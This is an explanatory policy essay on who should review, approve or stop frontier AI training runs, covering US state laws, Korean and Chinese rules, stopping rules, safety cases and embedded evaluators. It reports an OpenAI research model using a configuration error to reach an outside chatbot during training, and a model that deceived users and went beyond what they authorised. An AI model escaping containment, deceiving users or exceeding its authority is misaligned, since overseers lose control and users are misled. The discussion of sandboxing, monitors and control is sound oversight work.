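The strongest American proposal for duties before training was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting the initial training, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse
- be able to shut the model down completely
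- write a safety and security protocol and make senior staff responsible for carrying it out
- publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state attorney general.

The protocol had to explain how the developer would avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It also had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown. The coding company would have needed this protocol by 10 January. The protocol would have contained something close to a threat model and a set of stopping conditions, but not a data plan or a statement of the model's purpose.

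The attorney general would have received the protocol but would not have had to approve it. A violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the price of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The example run takes about 87 million chip-hours, or $175 million at $2 an hour, so the largest first penalty would have been about $17.5 million. Courts could also have ordered a company to stop. But a company that skipped the protocol and harmed nobody would have faced little risk of a penalty.

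Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Progress in training efficiency has strengthened the first objection, since compute is now an even poorer guide to capability. That objection supports choosing a better trigger, but it is a weak argument against requiring developers to write a protocol before they train.

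#### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the duties tied to initial training. Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer meets the compute threshold as soon as it begins training a model on which it intends to use that much compute.

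The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk and reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not have to describe this for the decision to start a training run. With each new release, the company publishes a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, with a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

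The coding company would need a framework before 10 January, but it would not have to write anything about this particular run. The first document about the new model might be the summary of internal risks, in the summer. The company would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life were in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.6% of the example run's compute cost.

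If a company's framework promises a review before every large training run, the company violates SB 53 by skipping one. The company can remove the promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because detailed promises expose them to penalties.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for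 later ones.

The newest state laws concern audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that in October California created a process for validating AI auditors, and that Illinois now requires safety audits. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework will examine the decision to start a training run only if the framework covers that decision.

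### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, monitor for accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The lifecycle includes training, but developers face no deadline tied to the start of a run, so a company could reasonably submit its first assessment after the run has started. The ministry can order a company to correct a failure and fine it up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, if it disobeys. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

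China has two rules that apply earlier, although neither was written mainly for catastrophic risks. A national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, requires developers to sample each data source before collecting from it. They must reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, and then filter what they collect. This checks data before training, but the standard's categories deal largely with political content, discrimination and individual rights, and a 5% limit would be far too loose for weapons research. In the example run of 40 trillion tokens, it would let up to 2 trillion harmful tokens reach the filter.

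China's measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require an organisation to get approval from an ethics committee before it starts research that poses ethical risks. The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse, and normally decides within 30 days. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include projects to develop models that can mobilise public opinion, or highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety or health is at risk.

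On paper, this is closer to a pre-run review than anything in American or European law. But the first committee usually belongs to the organisation proposing the research, and no frontier run is publicly known to have failed the review. Chinese companies that offer a model to the public must undergo a separate security assessment before launch, but the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models they keep for research.

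### Belfield's disclosure list

Most of these laws require companies to share information but don't give anyone the power to refuse a training run, so their effect depends largely on what information they require. Belfield proposes eight items that companies should share before a frontier run, to put into practice the promises they made in Seoul. The table compares his list with the rules that require the most information, and with SB 53.

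| Item to share before training | Commerce's 2024 proposal | EU Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Runs planned in the next six months | Not required in advance | No |
| Expected compute | Whether it exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Estimate, once the developer knows | No |
| Pretraining data | Only if Commerce asks | On request; public summary by release | No |
| Expected capability and risk | Only if Commerce asks | Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest risk level so far | No |
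| Monitoring during training | Only if Commerce asks | Planned test points, in the framework | General policy only |
| Clusters: location, owner, energy source, computing power | Location and power of the largest | No | No |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Yes | In the framework and model report | General policy only |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Results of completed tests | In the model report | Partly, at release |

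SB 1047 would have required developers to provide their security measures and some of their testing and monitoring plans before training. The current federal order doesn't require any of the eight items before a run, though developers may volunteer them.

The items are more useful together. Belfield suggests comparing the dataset, the compute, the length of the run and the expected capability with one another. If the coding company reported three months of training on 30,000 chips but forecast no improvement over its previous model, an official would have good reason to ask why it was spending the money. None of the laws requires companies to report all four before training, so nobody in government can make this comparison.

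The list also omits what the model is for, who will use it and which uses the company rules out, so a government could receive all eight items about OpenAI's research model without learning what the company was training it to do.

#### What to publish

Belfield is most confident about publishing the last item. Companies already name their outside testers after training, so naming them beforehand reveals little. It would also help the testers reserve staff and let the public check whether they got the time and support they were promised. The coding company would find it awkward to give testers only six days with the model in July if it had announced in January that they would have six weeks.

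On security, Belfield would have the company tell the public only whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the government the details, including where it falls on RAND's five-level scale. The company could also disclose a cluster's location only to the government if publishing it would increase the risk of attack. Belfield doubts that secrecy would achieve much for the largest sites, because satellite images can show their gas turbines and connections to power plants.

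The paper doesn't settle the other four cases, which are dates, compute, data and expected capability. Publishing them would help schools, job centres and other services prepare for a more capable model, but could also reveal a company's costs and plans to its rivals. A sensible starting point would be for the company to give the government all four before the run, and to publish the compute and a short description of the data at release, when rivals would gain less from them.

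#### Burden, trade secrets and security

The Commerce Department's figures support Belfield's view that sharing what companies already know would add little work. The department thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and estimated that answering its survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If only five companies had to reply, each would spend 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. At $150 an hour, that would cost each company $150,000, less than 0.1% of the example run's compute bill.

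That estimate covers only reporting. Companies with no written capability forecast most need to prepare one, and doing so would take them much longer.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern because a rival that knew when a run would end could rush out its own model first. Keeping the information within government would remove most of that risk. The Commerce Department planned to treat every answer as confidential under a law that bars publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

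Belfield also argues that a company should not raise antitrust concerns by disclosing its plans to the public or a government instead of a private group of competitors. This matters more now than it did in 2025 because, according to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. If companies had to notify a regulator, a careful one could disclose its plans without discussing them with its rivals.

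Belfield's answer on security is less complete. If developers publish some of the information and give the rest only to the government, the public can't see the rest, but a thief could still steal it from the government. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. The Commerce Department called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how the department should collect and store it.

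Officials could read the full threat model and security plan at the company's offices and keep only a digital fingerprint of each file instead of a copy. They could later use the fingerprint to check whether the company had changed the file.

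## Who should approve, delay or stop a run

In the United States and the European Union, the company that wants to train a frontier model also decides whether training may start. Careful review documents are of little use if nobody has to act on them. The company should record its decision in writing, and someone outside the team that wants the run should have the power to refuse it.

### What the decision should record

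Suppose the coding company finishes its five documents in December, a month before pretraining. The reviewers could then approve the run in a record of a few pages, containing:

- the decision, who made it, and when it lapses if the run has not started
- the case for proceeding
- the best case against proceeding, and the team's reply
- conditions the company must meet before it starts, such as hired attackers failing to copy files out of the cluster
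- stopping rules with numbers, and the name of the person who checks each one
- the later changes that reopen the review.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond.

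Appointing a dissenter is a good idea, but one who shares a manager with the training team may hold back criticism. The coding company could choose someone from another department and send that person's report to the reviewers unedited.

### A stopping rule for the example run

A rule such as "stop if the model becomes too dangerous" postpones the argument over what counts as too dangerous until stopping is most expensive. The coding company already has a better rule, which is to pause when the model breaks into 30 of the 100 simulated networks. It chose 30 on the assumption that the model would start at 15 and gain at most 11.5 points a week. If the model learns faster than that, a pause at 30 may come too late.

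A second rule can detect this early. With steady gains, the model should score about 20 after six days, or 25 if it is on track to reach the top of the range.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The checkpoint from day 6 of reinforcement learning, one try at each of the 100 networks |
| Trigger | A score of 26 or more |
| Who measures | Testers who do not report to the training team |
| Who acts | The head of safety; training pauses automatically if nobody responds within an hour of the result |
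| During the pause | No training, and no use of the checkpoints outside the test environment |
| What ends the pause | A new forecast, a new action level and the reviewers' written approval |

Suppose the checkpoint scores 29. That score doesn't trigger the first rule, but the model has gained 14 points in six days, or more than 16 a week, which triggers the second. The test takes five days, so the company gets the result and stops the run on day 11, when the model would already score about 41. Under the first rule alone, the company would wait for the next checkpoint and stop on day 13, at about 45. The second rule leaves a margin of 9 points below the capability threshold of 50 instead of 5, and the company wanted about 8 just to allow for chance.

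The rule will sometimes stop a run that is going as planned, because a model exactly on forecast would still score 26 or more by luck about one time in ten. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 30,000 chips idle for a five-day retest would cost about $7 million, or 4% of the run's compute bill. To make such pauses easier, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers have other useful projects ready for the idle chips and avoid firm promises to customers and investors about launch dates.

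A breach means the forecast was wrong, which may not be a reason to cancel the run. The model might learn quickly at first and then level off. The new forecast should use the results so far to address that possibility.

Discovering that a run should stop takes much longer than switching it off. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI can halt a model within 35 seconds of deciding to, and that requests to its frontier research models are blocked if the control system fails. The coding company's test takes five days, so it would gain far more from speeding up the test than from speeding up the shutdown.

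### Changes that reopen the review

A failed safeguard can invalidate the argument that a run is safe, even if the plan stays the same. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Any argument that the run was safe had depended on containment, so it needed rewriting even though the data and compute had not changed. OpenAI's guidelines now require the company to immediately begin a prepared plan to pause the affected training if someone finds a problem that may invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw.

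The coding company's record could sort later changes like this:

| Later change | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Total compute up to 5% above the approved plan | Records it |
| More environments of an approved kind | Has one reviewer inspect a sample |
| Extra hacking exercises, new tools or less readable reasoning | Gets a full review first |
| A safeguard fails, or an intruder reaches the training cluster | Pauses, then gets a full review |
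| The start slips by more than three months | Rewrites the forecast and threat model |

The company should measure every change against the plan the reviewers approved. If it measured each increase against the previous compute level instead, twelve increases of 4% would raise the compute by 60% without breaking the 5% limit.

### Responding to a worrying result

Worrying evidence from earlier models may justify delaying a scheduled run, and a bad checkpoint may justify pausing one in progress. In either case, Shevlane and colleagues give the developer three options: study why the problem arose, adjust the training method, or train a smaller or otherwise weaker model.

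The coding company should probably begin by studying the score of 29, because it doesn't yet know what to change. It could compare the checkpoints from days 4 and 6 and look at which tasks the model practised in between. If the hacking exercises caused the jump, the company could return to the earlier checkpoint and continue without them.

Shevlane and colleagues warn that adjustments should address the underlying problem, not just improve the test results. A model might score lower without the exercises only because it is less familiar with that kind of test. The company could check whether the ability quickly returns by fine-tuning a copy, in isolation, on a few similar networks.

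Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. This option is attractive because it would keep most of the investment, but it works only if the fault came from training done after the base model was trained.

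Training a smaller model saves the most money if the company chooses this before pretraining. Halving the example model to 200 billion active parameters would halve the pretraining compute, but the loss would rise by only about 0.01 under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. A somewhat smaller model may be nearly as capable, so the company should forecast its abilities before assuming it is safe. After pretraining, the company can still get a weaker model by ending reinforcement learning early.

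### A safety case for a model that does not exist

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Nuclear regulators require similar arguments before a company builds a power plant, so a safety case can be made before the system it covers is finished.

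The coding company can base its case for release on tests of the actual model and the filters around it. The model doesn't exist yet when the company seeks approval for training, so the company has to argue that it can contain any model within the forecast range, and that it will notice and stop the run in time if the model exceeds that range.

In the example, the company would argue that a model scoring up to 61 could not reach the internet from its sandbox, that nobody could copy 800 gigabytes of weights unnoticed, and that testers would detect a score above 30 within a week of training. It can gather evidence for all three claims before the run. There is a 10% chance that the model will score above 61, and in that case the argument depends entirely on the stopping rules.

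The safeguards also differ between the two cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the whole system matter more once staff or customers use the model. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its research systems or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

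Before a run, the company can only test its sandbox against models weaker than the one it will have to contain. The company could compensate by giving its current model the sandbox's source code and a known flaw to start from. If the model still fails to escape, the sandbox has some margin against a stronger successor, though nobody can say exactly how much.

A safety case for training also goes out of date faster than one for release, because the model changes throughout the run. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. Its guidelines for safety cases focus on reinforcement learning, when there is already a pretrained model to test. A safety case for a new pretraining run would have to rely more on forecasts.

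OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, because new abilities emerge at each level and the arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. Mowshowitz thinks that even following all the guidelines would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right for a stopping rule, because a record of ten blocked escapes is much more informative than one that shows only that no harm occurred.

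### Comparing the deciders

The people who know most about a run usually have the strongest reasons to want it to go ahead.

| Decider | Knowledge of the run | Independence | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Very high | Very low, because the run is their project | Immediate |
| Internal safety committee | High | Limited, because its members work for the company | Depends on company rules |
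| Board | Mostly what managers report | Moderate; directors also want the company to grow | Can overrule executives |
| Embedded outside evaluator | High where access is good | High, if the company neither controls its findings nor gives it other business | None so far |
| Regulator | Low without required reports | High, though open to political pressure | Whatever the law grants |

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. An internal oversight body, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, also has access to the case. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so the decision does not depend on a single level of management.

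Letting any one reviewer veto a run catches many more serious flaws than a majority vote if the reviewers think independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw. At least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will do so only 50% of the time. Individual vetoes also block more sound plans. If each reviewer objects to a sound plan 10% of the time, individual vetoes block 27% of sound plans, while a majority vote blocks about 3%. Individual vetoes still seem better for frontier runs, because a wrong refusal may delay a run by a few weeks, while a wrong approval can be impossible to undo.

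However, three executives who face the same deadline are not very independent. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said no new protections followed. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. The two employees had the relevant knowledge but no power to stop the tests.

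A board can overrule executives, but it may hear about a problem only if they choose to report it. A sensible arrangement would let the research lead propose the run, give the head of safety and a board committee separate vetoes, and have an outside evaluator report directly to the committee. A regulator could then focus on the largest runs and those where the evaluator and the company disagree.

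### How much access evaluators have received

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research makes the case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all internal use. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports its argument.

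Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

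METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic cannot block publication. Anthropic can seek redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. UA.News says Anthropic can request redactions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require them. The difference matters for a training run because a model's architecture may be what makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

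METR was the only evaluator at the highest level in October. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Six people can't examine everything a frontier company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. Reviewing one run would be more manageable for six people than auditing the whole company.

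Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria rule out financial dependence. The contract is small relative to Accenture's total business, so Accenture may not depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

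OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources it thinks that evaluator's assessment needs.

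Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether training rewarded a model for working against its developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase does not cover other runs. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

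OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

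Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers say they acted within their duties, and OpenAI denies dismissing people for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. A written list of what employees may share with evaluators would help.

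Anthropic has given one small team most of what it promised, while OpenAI has provided useful access to selected subjects. Neither company has announced that an evaluator can stop a run or must approve a training plan. METR could strongly criticize a plan and Anthropic could still start the run the next day, though it would have to explain its decision publicly.

### Proposals for government power

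#### From notification to approval

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out the most gradual route. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As models became more dangerous, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case covering expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs, which could not proceed unless regulators were convinced that the risks were low enough. Release would require a separate decision.

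Belfield also suggests that governments could enforce this by letting companies accumulate very large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply. This would be a much stronger deterrent than a fine, because a company can't train a frontier model without the chips. But it would miss the small, efficient runs that can now produce capable models.

#### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's proposal

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as both infeasible and undesirable, but his five principles for legislation would still give the government considerable power over training:

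1. Companies would assess the risks of training and internal deployment, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly employee-like access.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.
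5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle applies most directly to training. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. According to InfoCom, the fifth principle would also allow the government to block training if capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A regulator would have to rely on a forecast to apply that to a planned run.

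The speed limit could be a wait before a company uses a new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the best model already in use. These figures depend on a speculative model, but the mechanism is convincing. A wait restricts one tool for training the next model, and the company still decides whether to train it.

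OpenAI made a proposal on the same day as Amodei. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each shared limit. The proposal builds on Pachocki's and also starts with monitoring. It would cover training, but OpenAI addressed the call to other developers. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, which could perhaps judge whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient.

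#### The bills before Congress

Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than what Amodei's essay proposes. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, based on a Politico report of 16 October, describes a power to block only a model's release or use. To be blocked, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

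Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and would override some state laws.

The requirement that the risk be imminent suits a pre-run review particularly poorly. In December the coding company's plan threatens nobody immediately, because the model won't exist for months. By the time the danger is imminent, someone may already have stolen the weights.

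Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House in summer 2026. He was comparing the bills' overall strength, so his comment does not show whether the FRONTIER Act would give the government power over training. A bill can be stronger on testing and release without covering the decision to start a run.

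Bullock was harsher after Amodei's essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his complaint that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it included none of what the essay proposes. Amodei says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic's position will be clearer once the company has to support or oppose a bill that would let the government block training.

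The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would stop the example run without a review. The permanent ban would be harder to apply in advance, because an official would have to forecast whether a planned model would surpass human abilities.

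| Proposal | Power over training | Power over release or use |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's path | Notice, then a required assessment, then approval | A separate approval |
| Amodei's principles | Required assessment; government can block a run | Government can block either |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None | A judge can suspend a model that poses an imminent risk |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause on advanced development; permanent ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence banned altogether |

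None of these is law, and federal legislation would be hard to enact. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. He thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto is unlikely.

States could ask a court to halt training. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general asked in September for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. A judge deciding on such a request would have even less technical help than a regulator.

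### Objections to outside control

Officials can use a government veto without predicting everything a model will do. They can ask whether hired attackers got into the cluster, whether the stopping rules include numerical thresholds, and whether anyone has tested the switch that stops the run. Critics argue that officials don't understand frontier models well enough to use a veto, but agencies can hire specialists and rely on evaluators who already work inside the companies.

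Westover and Sheffield take this objection further, arguing, according to Common Dreams, that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a future model could be. Companies could then continue dangerously with a stamp of approval. This is the most serious objection, and appointing better officials would not resolve it. Reviewers can respond only by refusing a run when nobody can make a convincing case for it. If models become much more capable and methods of assessing them do not improve, such refusals should become common, and the review would work much like the pause that Sanders and Casar want.

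Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the people who would hold the power to stop it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An official could use a veto to punish a company or favour its rival. Written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court would reduce that danger.

The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will approve almost everything. If silence counts as refusal, an agency can block a run by doing nothing. One solution is a 30-day limit with a single extension, after which the regulator has to justify any further delay to a judge.

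Le Pogam also argues that the leading companies can afford lawyers, help write the rules and then shut out newcomers. A $500,000 review would add 0.3% to the example run's $175 million compute bill, but 12.5% to a $4 million run like Magic's. A government could reduce this burden by publishing template documents and paying for small developers' evaluators. Exempting small developers completely would be a mistake, because an efficient one may produce a dangerous model for very little money.

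Foreign competition is a harder problem. If an outside review added 30 days to each of two frontier runs a year, American companies could lose six months over three years, the lower end of the lead over China that Amodei describes. Most of a review can happen while the company prepares its chips and data, so approved runs should lose much less. Amodei would also protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and securing model weights. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument is weaker if reviewers repeatedly refuse runs, and an agreement with China would then matter much more.

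Companies may also game the written assessments, as Mowshowitz fears, though he values the existing ones because they often reveal things that embarrass their authors. Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would partly address this by requiring independent evaluation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so companies could not pick the most lenient one. The framework also includes civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers. Applying these measures before a run would make lying riskier, but would not prevent honest forecasts from being badly wrong.

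If reviewers cannot refuse a dangerous run, reviewing it is nearly useless, even if their reviews improve the plans for harmless runs. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who criticises OpenAI for assuming that its reinforcement learning must take place and then trying to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow the training only if the company could guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems. No company can give an absolute guarantee, but Heelan is right to put the burden of proof on the company. The coding company could make refusal realistic by deciding before the review what its staff and 30,000 chips will do if the run is refused.
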